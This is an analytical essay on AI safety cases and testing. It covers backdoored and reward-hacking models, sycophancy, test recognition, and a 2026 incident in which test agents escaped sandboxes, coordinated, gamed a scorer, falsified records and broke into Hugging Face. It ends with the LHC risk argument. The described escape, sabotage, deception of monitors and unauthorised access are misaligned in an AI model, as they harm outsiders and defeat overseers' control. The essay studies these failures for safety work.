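In another version, the assistant wrote flawed code only when the request contained a trigger phrase. The trained model gave misaligned answers about half the time when the phrase was present and less than 0.1 per cent of the time when it was absent. A tester who did not know the phrase would almost certainly have passed the model. Betley and colleagues planted the trigger deliberately, so the experiment shows that such a fault is possible and hard to find, but not that released models contain one.

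Other researchers soon reproduced the effect by training models on bad medical advice and risky financial advice, including models with as few as half a billion parameters. Researchers at OpenAI identified a pattern of internal activity, associated with unsavoury characters, that predicted the misaligned behaviour. They also found that training on a few hundred examples of good behaviour could largely reverse it, which is encouraging for developers who have noticed the problem.

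An Anthropic experiment in late 2025 came closer to ordinary development. Researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where the cheats worked. The model learned to cheat and also became more broadly misaligned. When asked to help write a tool for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the work about 12 per cent of the time. Standard safety training made it behave well in conversations that resembled the training, but much of the misbehaviour remained when it worked as an agent. Testing it only through chat would have made the safety training appear successful.

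### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter people. Users posted examples of it praising absurd business ideas and supporting decisions to stop taking medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

According to OpenAI's account, the update's scores on the standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. It gave more weight to the good results than to the testers' impressions, which it later called the wrong decision.

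The cause was probably a combination of changes that had each looked helpful. One of them trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often approve of agreement, and OpenAI thought that the new signal had weakened an older one that limited flattery. The trial with users had a similar weakness, since it also measured what people liked. A test for sycophancy would have been easy to write, but someone had to anticipate the problem. OpenAI has since added such a test.

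The same episode shows the value of quick withdrawal. The fault was visible, and OpenAI could restore the previous version within about a day. But the update had gone to a service with roughly 500 million weekly users, so in a few days it reached more people than most products ever do.

Flattery and other faults build up over a conversation. Business Standard reports that Anthropic published a paper in November 2026 criticising tests that consist of a single request. In one example, a user gradually presents a romance scam as help for a widowed relative who wants a financially secure partner, and each question looks harmless on its own. The paper also criticises tests that count refusals, because a model that refuses every question about suicide would score well without helping anyone.

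### Models that recognise tests

A test is also less informative if the model recognises that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. In one experimental OpenAI training run, the measured rate of evaluation awareness rose from 2 per cent to 20.6 per cent. The drivers in the Nagoya stadium were unusually careful on their first day, and a model might be careful during a test for a similar reason. This could happen without any intent to deceive, because a model trained to do what graders reward could learn what graders look for.

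There is some evidence that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising tests in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the model misbehaved more often in some tests. This suggests that its good test results depended partly on recognising that it was being tested.

Models probably don't recognise tests at random. Scenarios that offer a model an obvious chance to do something terrible tend to look the most artificial, so testers may underestimate misbehaviour most where the stakes are highest. If recognition were random, and a model behaved perfectly in the 20.6 per cent of tests it recognised, testers would underestimate its misbehaviour by only about a fifth, which would be a nuisance rather than a disaster.

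Researchers also usually measure models' awareness of being tested from what they write in their chain of thought. OpenAI's measure for Astra, for example, covers only what the model writes. *Claude Opus 4.6*, from the newsletter thezvi, quotes Anthropic as finding that Opus 4.6 could often distinguish evaluations from real use without saying so. As models get better at controlling their written reasoning, a falling rate of measured awareness could mean either that they recognise fewer tests or that they just mention it less.

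*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, another LessWrong critique, argues that Anthropic underestimated the model's evaluation awareness. It adds that many of the automated judges came from the same family as the model they were judging, so their agreement might reflect shared assumptions. It concludes that some of the verdicts are more confident than the methods allow, but does not claim that Opus 4.8 is unsafe. This criticism seems right, and more realistic tests would help. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), the company has added longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents, though it accepts that its testing still has limits.

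### Problems that tests caught

Testing sometimes stops a model from being released. In late September 2026, OpenAI scrapped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In a Wall Street Journal interview quoted by the newsletter thezvi, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than GPT-6 Astra on alignment tests. It was not always honest with users about what it had done, and it continued with tasks without asking permission. It also sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

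OpenAI abandoned a release less than a month after the previous one, so the tests clearly had some influence. They were also well suited to these faults, which occurred often enough to appear in a sample and could be compared with a predecessor's record. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described abandoning the release as a normal business decision, since users would not have liked the model. A fault that made a model more popular, as flattery did at first, would be a harder test of the same procedure.

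In 2025 the testing organisation Apollo Research advised Anthropic not to release an early version of Claude Opus 4, because it schemed and deceived too readily. Anthropic's own testers found that early versions would follow harmful instructions from the business deploying them, and traced this partly to a set of training examples left out by accident. Anthropic corrected the problem before release.

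The public record cannot show what share of problems such tests catch, because developers choose which caught problems to disclose and missed ones become known only when something goes wrong. Researchers can get a rough idea by planting a fault on purpose and seeing whether testers find it. In another 2025 experiment, Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, and the fourth, which had no access to the model's weights or training data, did not. Four teams are too few for a reliable rate, but the result suggests that outside testers need more access than the ability to send a model questions.

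### The dispute over method

Some safety engineers think that AI developers use the term "safety case" without following the practice behind it. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, observe that much of the AI literature justifies safety cases by their success in aviation and nuclear power. That justification holds only if AI developers also adopt those industries' methods. Engineers there start the safety case when they start the design and keep it up to date until they retire the system. AI researchers have mostly written about a case made after the model is finished and testers have found nothing wrong.

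They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and that testing is only one step among many. For an AI model, those decisions would include which data to leave out of training and whether to adopt a new design that makes the model's reasoning harder to read. They also criticise details of the 2024 template. For example, it supports the claim about novel cyberattacks with evidence of monitoring, but doesn't explain why monitoring would make the claim true.

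The criticism of the template is correct, but the general criticism is somewhat out of date as a description of current practice. Anthropic's August 2026 argument includes claims about how it trained its models, and OpenAI now requires an alignment evaluation before its own staff can use an Astra model widely. Neither is a safety case maintained from the first design decision, and OpenAI calls full safety cases, including for training runs, an aspiration.

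The comparison to aircraft is also limited because aerospace engineers know fairly well how a thicker spar or a second pump affects safety, while AI developers often do not know what a change in training will do, as the experiments with insecure code showed. A record of careful decisions is weaker evidence of safety when nobody knows which decisions matter. Feakins and colleagues give the example of a training method that cut the rate of scheming from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent, and treat the remainder as a risk the developer might accept. But those rates came from tests, and the models may have recognised some of them as tests. Arguments from development still depend on testing, although they give critics more to examine.

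Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, has a different objection. According to Feakins and colleagues, he thinks that writing safety cases worsens reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Someone assigned to argue that a model is safe will tend to find reasons why it is. The Nimrod safety case shows that this can happen in a mature industry with independent advisers. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. Safety cases should work that way, but the Nimrod team had the same guidance and it did not prevent the problem.

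Clymer and colleagues suggested that reviewers should also read a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that authorities such as Britain's Ministry of Defence have considered and rejected risk cases, and that their inventors meant them to replace safety cases, not accompany them. These are weak reasons to dismiss the idea for AI, because a developer has far more to gain from release than most of its critics have from delay. Paying someone capable to argue the other side would correct for that imbalance cheaply.

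Marie Buhl and colleagues defended safety cases for frontier AI in 2024, arguing that a safety case makes the developer responsible for showing that its model is safe and lets it use whatever evidence suits a technology with few settled standards. The template, which Buhl also helped write, adds the best argument for the practice, which is that developers already reason from test results to safety, so writing the reasoning down lets others see where they disagree. Readers can object to the missing step about novel attacks, for example, because Goemans and colleagues made their reasoning explicit.

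The two sides disagree less than it appears. Greenblatt worries mainly about who writes the safety case and what they want to conclude, while Buhl defends safety cases mainly for what readers can do with them. A case that outsiders can read and challenge may be useful even if its author was biased, but one that stays inside the company has little to protect it from failing as the Nimrod safety case did.

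### Analysing the whole system

A list of dangerous abilities is a poor guide to accidents in which every part does its job. Nancy Leveson, who had tested separately written programs with John Knight in the 1980s, later developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, for accidents of this kind. It treats safety as a problem of control and has four steps:

1. Decide which losses matter and which hazards, or states of the system, could lead to them.
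2. Draw the control structure, showing who or what gives instructions to each part and what information comes back.
3. For each instruction, ask how it could be unsafe. Someone might fail to give it, give it when it is harmful, give it at the wrong time, or stop too soon or continue too long.
4. Work out what could cause each unsafe instruction, including false or missing information.

OpenAI's monitoring of Astra is a simple example. Automated monitors read what the model writes and does, and alert staff who can stop its work. Staff might never tell it to stop, or might do so only after an agent has sent data outside the company. One possible cause is that no alert arrived because the model wrote nothing incriminating in its chain of thought. Another is that staff had received so many false alerts that they no longer read them promptly. A test of the model alone would not reveal the second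 cause, because it arises from how the people and software work together.

In 2025 Simon Mylius applied STPA to a published sketch of a control argument for an AI agent, and found causes of failure that a less structured analysis might miss. Goemans and colleagues mention STPA as a way to check that a list of risks is complete, but it cannot guarantee this, because the analysts have to know the control structure and think of the causes. It also does not estimate how likely each failure is. It is most useful for finding out what to test and whom to ask.

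In 2025, Habli and colleagues at the University of York proposed a broader framework, the BIG argument, for "balanced, integrated and grounded". A balanced case weighs safety alongside matters such as privacy and fairness, and states the trade-offs. An integrated case connects the technical argument to the social and ethical one, so that a reader can trace who is responsible for what. A grounded case follows established safety practice, which includes considering the setting and matching effort to the risk. Under this framework, a model would have its own case, and each system that uses it, such as one in a hospital, would have another.

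This would correct a weakness, since a general-purpose model may be safe as a writing assistant and dangerous with access to a hospital's records. But a developer whose model runs inside thousands of applications cannot write a case for each, and many of the businesses that build them know little about the model. The BIG argument makes clear that somebody should be responsible for each use, but it does not give those businesses the knowledge they lack.

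Safety cases could also change as evidence arrives, as Carmen Cârlan and colleagues proposed in 2024, using the cyber template as their example. Each claim would be linked to a measurement, such as a score on a set of hacking challenges, and software would flag the claim when the measurement crossed a limit. Staff would then have to repair the argument or restrict the model. Such a system would have flagged the use of Cybench long before models solved all of it.

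Automatic updating of a safety case works only for claims tied to a metric. It would have given no warning about GPT-4o's sycophancy in April 2025, because OpenAI was not measuring sycophancy and its other measurements were favourable. For a model with published weights, the software could report that the safety case had failed, but the developer could not act on the report.

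## The 2026 agent incidents and safety cases for training

Safety cases for releasing a model usually rest on the assumption that it can do little harm before release. This assumption was reasonable while models under test could only produce text for their testers. An AI agent can run programs and send data over networks, so it can harm outsiders while its developer is still finding out what it can do. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets for other developers.

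### What OpenAI took to be safe

OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises. In each, an agent had to attack a piece of software through a specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, as proof. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company left off many of the safeguards that its customers' models have, to measure the models' full ability. The test was therefore safe only if the agents could not escape their sandboxes, the isolated virtual computers in which they worked. OpenAI also assumed that the agents could not communicate with one another, and it did not run its usual monitors of models' written reasoning on these tests.

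The agents escaped their sandboxes and found ways to exchange messages. The dates below come from the technical report OpenAI published in August.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During a training run, an agent leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file. |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission. Around this time, an OpenAI team notices some of the messages and internet use. |
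| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the agents' message board. They let the test continue. |
| 5 July | After the agents' activity causes an outage, OpenAI takes the affected service offline and starts repairs. |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests. |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board and reach the internet again. |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion. |
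| 19 and 20 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to stop the tests and connect its agents with the intrusion. |

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and copied four private code repositories. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data.

The repairs in early July illustrate why Littlewood wanted engineers to treat a repaired program as new. OpenAI closed the routes it knew about, and the agents found another about a day after the tests resumed.

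### The agents and the scorer

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, the critic of safety cases, to investigate. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), draws on six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the main message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Of the 533 agents active on the board when the attack began, over 90 per cent soon took part.

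Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked, not to steal the answers to the exercises, as early reports had said. Within hours of starting the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any exercise. But they had read the research paper describing ExploitGym and inferred that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag, so they searched Hugging Face for records of other runs that might reveal how to pass this check. OpenAI had not implemented the check, so the flags alone would have been enough.

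How to prevent such attacks depends on the agents' motive. If the agents had been seeking only the answers, OpenAI could have responded by hiding them better. But an agent trying to satisfy a scorer may attack anything it expects to contain information about the scorer, and a developer cannot easily list all these targets in advance.

The conclusion about motive seems well founded, because the agents wrote about the scorer at length in their reasoning and apparently did not try to disguise that reasoning. But the investigators could not question the main model. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts and too little time to read them, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part in the attack. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that they did not notice Sol lying but were "not confident we would have detected it if it occurred".

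One of the investigators, Ajeya Cotra, wrote that, compared with the incidents of six months earlier, this one felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". That figure is hard to interpret. The agents gained a great deal of access, and most of those on the board joined in even though they recognised the attack was outside their task. But the deception the investigators found was aimed at an automated scorer, not at people, and the attack faded once many of the agents' runs had ended.

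### How much of it was emergent

Nobody designed the group, which began when an agent with an impossible exercise posted a request for help on a board that others could see. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had joined and posted over a thousand messages. Their discoveries stayed on the board, so it became more useful to each agent that found it later. The agents divided up the work, and one sent about a tenth of all assignments during its active periods. Some ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of passing, to get information for others. But agents also blocked one another's work and ignored requests to pause, and a few refused to take part.

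Here an inspector could have found cheating in a single agent's transcript, whereas in the flash crash each trading program did roughly what its owner had asked. OpenAI had also introduced most of the contributing factors itself. According to its report, as quoted by CyberScoop, the company trained the main model to advance "persistence and multiagent collaboration". OpenAI thinks this training led some agents to look for partners even on tasks they were supposed to do alone. It also found that a successful cheat during training had earned a high score, which reinforced the cheating.

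The coordination was therefore emergent only in the weak sense. It surprised OpenAI's leaders, but it followed from the agents' existing habits and a place where they could leave messages. Nobody could have learned from one agent how much the group would achieve. Wijk and colleagues judged that the agents reached several results that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it ran for a very long time. This is a problem for inability arguments, because developers often test one agent at a time. A developer could correctly show that a single agent falls below a danger threshold and still underestimate what 1,000 copies could do together.

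### Whether anyone could have foreseen it

OpenAI's technical report gives the cause as "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible exercises, persistent models and messages between agents. "Rare" seems too strong, because OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises (22 per cent), and 93 per cent of the exercises discussed on the board were among those 198. OpenAI had trained the main model to be persistent, and agents had been leaving one another messages since May.

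Some OpenAI staff had already seen the behaviour. On 27 June, responders traced the alert to agents that were using an improvised message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the outage a week later did not know about the board or understand its significance. This is more like the ordinary failings that Perrow blamed for most disasters than like his normal accidents.

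Other developers had similar trouble. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR, in a study of internal models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had documented 44 incidents by May 2026 in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some agents escaped from sandboxes or tried to hide what they had done. *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, from the newsletter thezvi, discusses another OpenAI model, which the company took offline after it got around its restrictions. The newsletter argues that none of this was really unexpected, and that a developer cannot rely for long on catching escape attempts while models get better at making them.

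People could therefore foresee that agents would try to break out, and some did. The target and the number of agents were much harder to predict, but OpenAI did not need to predict either to stop the tests in June.

### Safety cases for training

After July it made little sense to leave the safety argument until training had finished. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl et al., 2024) had already said that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, and it counted training as development.

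In late September 2026 OpenAI proposed that developers write a structured safety case before frontier reinforcement learning goes ahead. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and the training strengthens whatever behaviour earned high scores. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes three supports for the case:

- Alignment training should keep the model from learning to misbehave. Developers would check the training tasks for faults, penalise attempts to hack the test environment, and set limits on how far a model may recognise tests before the run has to stop.
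- Containment should keep the model inside its sandbox. Developers would use partly trained versions of the model to attack their own systems, including every service that the model could reach during training.
- Monitoring should catch misbehaviour as it happens. Monitors would alert staff and could pause a run automatically, and developers would store records of the agents' activity where nobody could alter them.

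The guidelines also say that automated graders should not see the model's written reasoning. If graders scored it, the model could learn to write innocent-looking reasoning whatever it was doing, and the monitors that read the reasoning would become much less useful.

Several senior managers would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* lists a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The managers in charge of the run would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. Individual vetoes are a good idea, because one doubtful manager can stop a run without persuading the others. But the reviewers all work for the company that wants the model, and they would all read the same document.

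OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power because of "the emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability". An aircraft changes little while engineers assess it, but a model changes throughout training, so a safety case could be correct when a run starts and wrong before it ends. OpenAI found that unauthorised messages and attempts to probe the test environment both became more common over the course of one run that contributed to the main model in the July attack.

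Emergent complexity explains only some of what went wrong in July. OpenAI had monitors but did not run them on the tests, and its staff let the agents continue after finding the message board. A developer can correct both failings without understanding how new abilities arise.

The proposal covers only reinforcement learning, not deployment inside or outside the company. Feakins and colleagues had earlier objected to making a separate safety case for each stage, because decisions at one stage affect the others. The July incident supports their objection. While the first message board existed, OpenAI trained the agents that built the second one, so a fault in the training environment probably influenced their behaviour in later tests. The guidelines partly address this problem by recommending that developers trace where a misaligned model has been used, for example to generate data or to grade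 other models.

*Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, from the newsletter thezvi, doubts that the proposal would be enough but says carrying it out in full would be a great improvement. It also reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a safety standards body by early 2027. The body could supply some of the outside judgement that the vetoes lack, depending on how independent it is of the three companies.

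### Pauses and staged reviews

By 25 July OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the main model involved. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It delayed its largest planned run for longer while using smaller runs to test its safeguards. Under a new rule, staff who receive a serious alert should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimated that monitoring would add 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

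In September another agent got past OpenAI's internet restrictions during training and sent questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. (Its decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, announced soon afterwards, concerned a different model.) Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitors flagged the September breach within 15 minutes and that a person began to review it three minutes later. In July, the alert that led OpenAI to stop the agents came 11 days after they got back onto the internet.

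The faster response is an improvement, but the second breach suggests that the August repairs left other gaps. A pause gives engineers time to look for those gaps but doesn't show that they have found them all, so the decision to restart needs its own safety argument.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes three stages: research, use by the company's employees, and release to outsiders. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next. During research, OpenAI relies mostly on sandboxes and monitoring, because it does not yet know how well aligned the model is. As the model gains wider access, OpenAI relies more on alignment and on controls built into the product. It now trains frontier models without live internet access, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the training systems.

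This is staged release with training as the first stage. The change is sensible because the July agents did their damage before anyone had decided to release them. But it works only if agents are contained during training, and Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee containment.

### When one cause defeats every layer

OpenAI's answer is to use several layers of protection, so that if one fails, another prevents the harm or at least raises an alarm. As with voting among flight programs, how much this helps depends on whether the layers fail separately. Suppose that three layers miss a dangerous action with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, and that there is also a probability c that a single cause defeats all three. If the layers otherwise fail independently, then:

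chance that all three fail = c + (1 − c) × p₁p₂p₃

If each of the three layers misses one dangerous action in 100 and they fail independently, all three miss only one in a million. But if a common cause defeats all three for one action in 1,000, together they miss about one in 1,000. Adding a fourth layer would hardly change that if the same cause defeated it too. OpenAI's technical report therefore calls for independent controls, but several causes could affect all of OpenAI's layers.

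The most worrying of these is growing ability, because it could weaken all three layers at about the same time. A more capable model is better at finding flaws in a sandbox. It may also be better at controlling the reasoning that monitors read, as Astra is, and at recognising the tests that developers use to judge alignment.

Another is a shared belief among staff. In July, confidence in the sandboxes helped justify running the tests without the usual safeguards, and may explain why nobody thought the monitors were needed. OpenAI had several layers of protection, but most were switched off for these tests.

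The layers also increasingly consist of AI models. OpenAI's monitoring starts with probes of a model's internal activity, then uses other models to review its reasoning and investigate its actions. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon. If the reviewing models share a blind spot with the model they review, or hide its misbehavior, several checks could fail together. Greenblatt saw no strong reason to think that the models helping his investigation would sabotage it, but he expects that to change.

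Finally, different safeguards may depend on the same records. Wijk and colleagues found that in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent had made the record misrepresent what it had done. These were small tests, and the preparations for them were visible in the transcripts. Unalterable storage would stop agents from editing a record later, but it wouldn't stop them from creating a false one.

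For a positive safety case, a developer would need evidence about how often the other layers work when one has already failed. OpenAI has some limited evidence from replaying the July incident with its new monitors, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI had used lessons from that incident to improve the monitors, so the replay is weak evidence of how they would handle an unfamiliar one. The September breach is a better test because it was new. After one success, the formula that Littlewood and Strigini used for a method's past record gives a probability of two in three that the monitors will catch the next escape. That estimate is too high if other escapes went unnoticed.

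OpenAI also reports that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software. That is encouraging, but the danger may not fall in proportion when there are many agents. A single request for help started the July message board, so a hundredfold reduction might prevent such a group from forming or only delay it.

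OpenAI's layers therefore give good reason to expect that it would catch another incident like the one in July. They are not yet a positive safety case for more capable models, because OpenAI has not shown that at least one layer would still work against them. It could strengthen the argument by planting escapes without telling the monitoring team, or by using monitors built by another company. Neither step would remove every shared cause of failure, but OpenAI could at least use the results to measure how often the layers fail together.

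OpenAI's most recent proposal addresses part of this problem. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), published on 1 December, the company wants developers to show that their safeguards are adequate before their models cross each agreed level of capability. The criteria for the first level would focus on whether people can still monitor the models, because OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models improve. The proposal does not settle who would enforce the levels.

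OpenAI would define the levels partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much better at planning an escape without reaching the level that would require its developer to demonstrate new safeguards.

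## The Large Hadron Collider and rules for deciding by the worst case

In 2008 CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, was about to start the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which would smash protons together at higher energies than any earlier machine. A few critics feared that the collisions might destroy the Earth. Hugging Face could repair the damage that OpenAI's agents did, but this accident would leave nobody to make repairs. According to Reason's *A 1-in-1,000 Chance of Gotterdammerung*, opponents sued in Hawaii and at the European Court of Human Rights to stop the start-up planned for 10 September.

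CERN could not safely test the collider's risks by running it. Its physicists instead argued that similar collisions had already happened many times in nature without disaster. Some philosophers replied that even an excellent argument may be wrong, and that a small chance of error matters when the whole Earth is at stake.

### The cosmic-ray argument

The critics worried about four things, none of which anyone has observed:

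- A vacuum bubble could form if empty space is able to settle into a state of lower energy. It would expand at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.
- A magnetic monopole would be a particle with a single magnetic pole. Some theories allow monopoles to break up protons.
- A strangelet would be a clump of matter containing strange quarks, heavier relatives of the quarks in ordinary nuclei. It might convert ordinary matter into more of itself.
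- A microscopic black hole might settle inside the Earth and gradually swallow it.

Cosmic rays are fast particles from space, and some hit the atmosphere with far more energy than the LHC can produce. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), CERN's official assessment, estimated that a ray energetic enough to match the LHC hits any given square centimetre of the Earth about once in 600,000 years. But the Earth has a surface of 5 × 10¹⁸ square centimetres and is 4.5 billion years old, so more than 3 × 10²² such rays have hit it. CERN expected about 10¹⁷ collisions in each of the LHC's two main detectors over the life of the experiments. By the review's estimate, cosmic rays had already produced the equivalent of the whole programme about 100,000 times on Earth, a billion times on the Sun and 10³¹ times across the visible universe.

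The physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees had already used this argument about vacuum bubbles in 1983. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study, recounts that defenders of the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) on Long Island used it again when people raised similar fears in 1999.

### Slow black holes and dense stars

Ellis and colleagues acknowledged a gap in the argument. The Earth may have survived cosmic-ray collisions only because any dangerous particles they created passed straight through it. A cosmic ray hits a particle that is almost at rest, so anything the collision creates keeps moving at close to the speed of light. In the LHC, two beams meet head-on, so a new particle may be slow enough to stay in the Earth.

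For black holes, physicists filled this gap with a series of arguments, each meant to hold if the one before it failed. The first was that a microscopic black hole should vanish almost at once. Under Einstein's theory of gravity, the LHC could not make one. Some theories with extra dimensions of space allow it, but the black hole should then decay within about 10⁻²⁷ seconds, through a process Stephen Hawking described in the 1970s. Nobody has observed this process directly. Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, concede that Hawking's original derivation used doubtful assumptions, but report that several later ones reach the same result without them. Quantum mechanics also gives a more general reason to expect decay, because if ordinary particles can combine into a black hole, it can turn back into ordinary particles.

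If black holes did not decay, most would still carry an electric charge, because the quarks that formed them do. Charged black holes made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth and the Sun, where billions would have collected by now without visible effect. A dangerous black hole would therefore have to be both stable and neutral, which is an odd combination because the process that would remove its charge relies on much the same physics as decay.

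Giddings and Mangano nevertheless assumed that such black holes exist, and examined white dwarfs and neutron stars, the remnants of dead stars. These are dense enough to stop even a fast, neutral black hole, which would then consume the star far sooner than a similar one would consume the Earth. Yet astronomers observe some that are a billion or more years old.

How fast a black hole grows depends on the distance at which gravity stops behaving as it does in three dimensions. If that distance is below about 20 nanometres, a black hole would grow too slowly to threaten the Earth within the lifetime of the solar system. If it is above about 1.5 nanometres, the old stars should no longer exist. These ranges overlap, so they cover every case. Giddings and Mangano assumed the fastest possible growth in the Earth and the slowest possible growth in the stars, so any errors should lead them to overestimate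 the danger.

Physicists used different evidence to address the fear of strangelets. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, the assessment for the earlier machine, points to the Moon, which has no atmosphere to shield it and has survived billions of years of collisions between heavy nuclei. That argument depends on an assumption about how fast the strangelets would move. A separate argument without that assumption is that strangelets made in the space between stars would have ended up inside new stars and made them explode, and astronomers have not seen such explosions. Ellis and colleagues add that strangelets are very unlikely to form in collisions of heavy nuclei because the collisions reach more than a trillion degrees.

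### Fixed laws and a natural precedent

This reasoning works because protons do not adapt. Two protons that collide with a given energy follow the same laws in the collider as in nature, whereas a trading program may respond to a new rival in a way it never responded to earlier ones. The one difference that mattered was speed, and physicists could calculate its effect. Unlike any list of tests for a new aircraft or AI model, the argument also covers dangers that nobody has thought of, as long as natural collisions would cause them too.

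The Nimrod's safety team also relied on a long record without disaster, but the collider's record is far longer and closer to the conditions in question. Its length matters because, by the 3/n rule, 100,000 programmes on Earth without a catastrophe would only limit the risk to about 3 in 100,000 per programme. With the 6.5 billion people alive at the time, that would allow an average of nearly 200,000 deaths per programme. The Sun's record lowers the figure to about 20, and the record of other stars makes it negligible.

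Part of this record is weaker evidence than it looks, because people can observe only a past in which their own planet survived. The physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed this out in 2005. Even if such collisions destroyed most planets, the few remaining observers would still look back on billions of years without such a disaster. By then RHIC had been running for five years on the basis of a safety report that did not account for this problem.

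The objection applies to vacuum bubbles, because a bubble would destroy its observers as soon as it reached them, but it largely does not apply to distant white dwarfs, which could collapse without harming anyone on Earth. Tegmark and Bostrom reasoned that if catastrophes like vacuum bubbles were common, people would probably find themselves on a planet that formed earlier than Earth. From this they concluded that the risk from accelerators is below one in a trillion a year. *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* argues that a planet's formation date does not generally reveal how often catastrophes happen, and that Tegmark and Bostrom's own premises would support a much weaker limit on the risk from accelerators.

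The LHC has produced collisions since 2009 without harm, as the physicists expected. This adds little to the much longer record of similar collisions in nature.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Michelangelo Mangano, who helped write both the official review and the study of black holes, defended the collider at a conference in Oxford in July 2008. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that he spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why such a figure should not settle the matter. An expert who calculates a probability is really giving the probability on the assumption that the calculation is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. Then:

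P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in 1,000 chance that the report contains a serious flaw, and that if it does, the chance of catastrophe is also one in 1,000. The reader should then believe:

P(X) = (10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 10⁻⁶

The answer is about one in a million, 1,000 times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. If the report's figure had been 10⁻⁴⁰ instead of one in a billion, the answer would hardly change. Once an estimate is much smaller than the chance of a serious mistake, making it smaller is almost pointless, and effort is better spent checking the argument.

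Ord and colleagues looked for evidence of how often scientific arguments fail. Journals in a large biomedical database had retracted about six papers in 100,000, but a statistical model suggested that the rate would be between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, though physics may have fewer errors than medicine.

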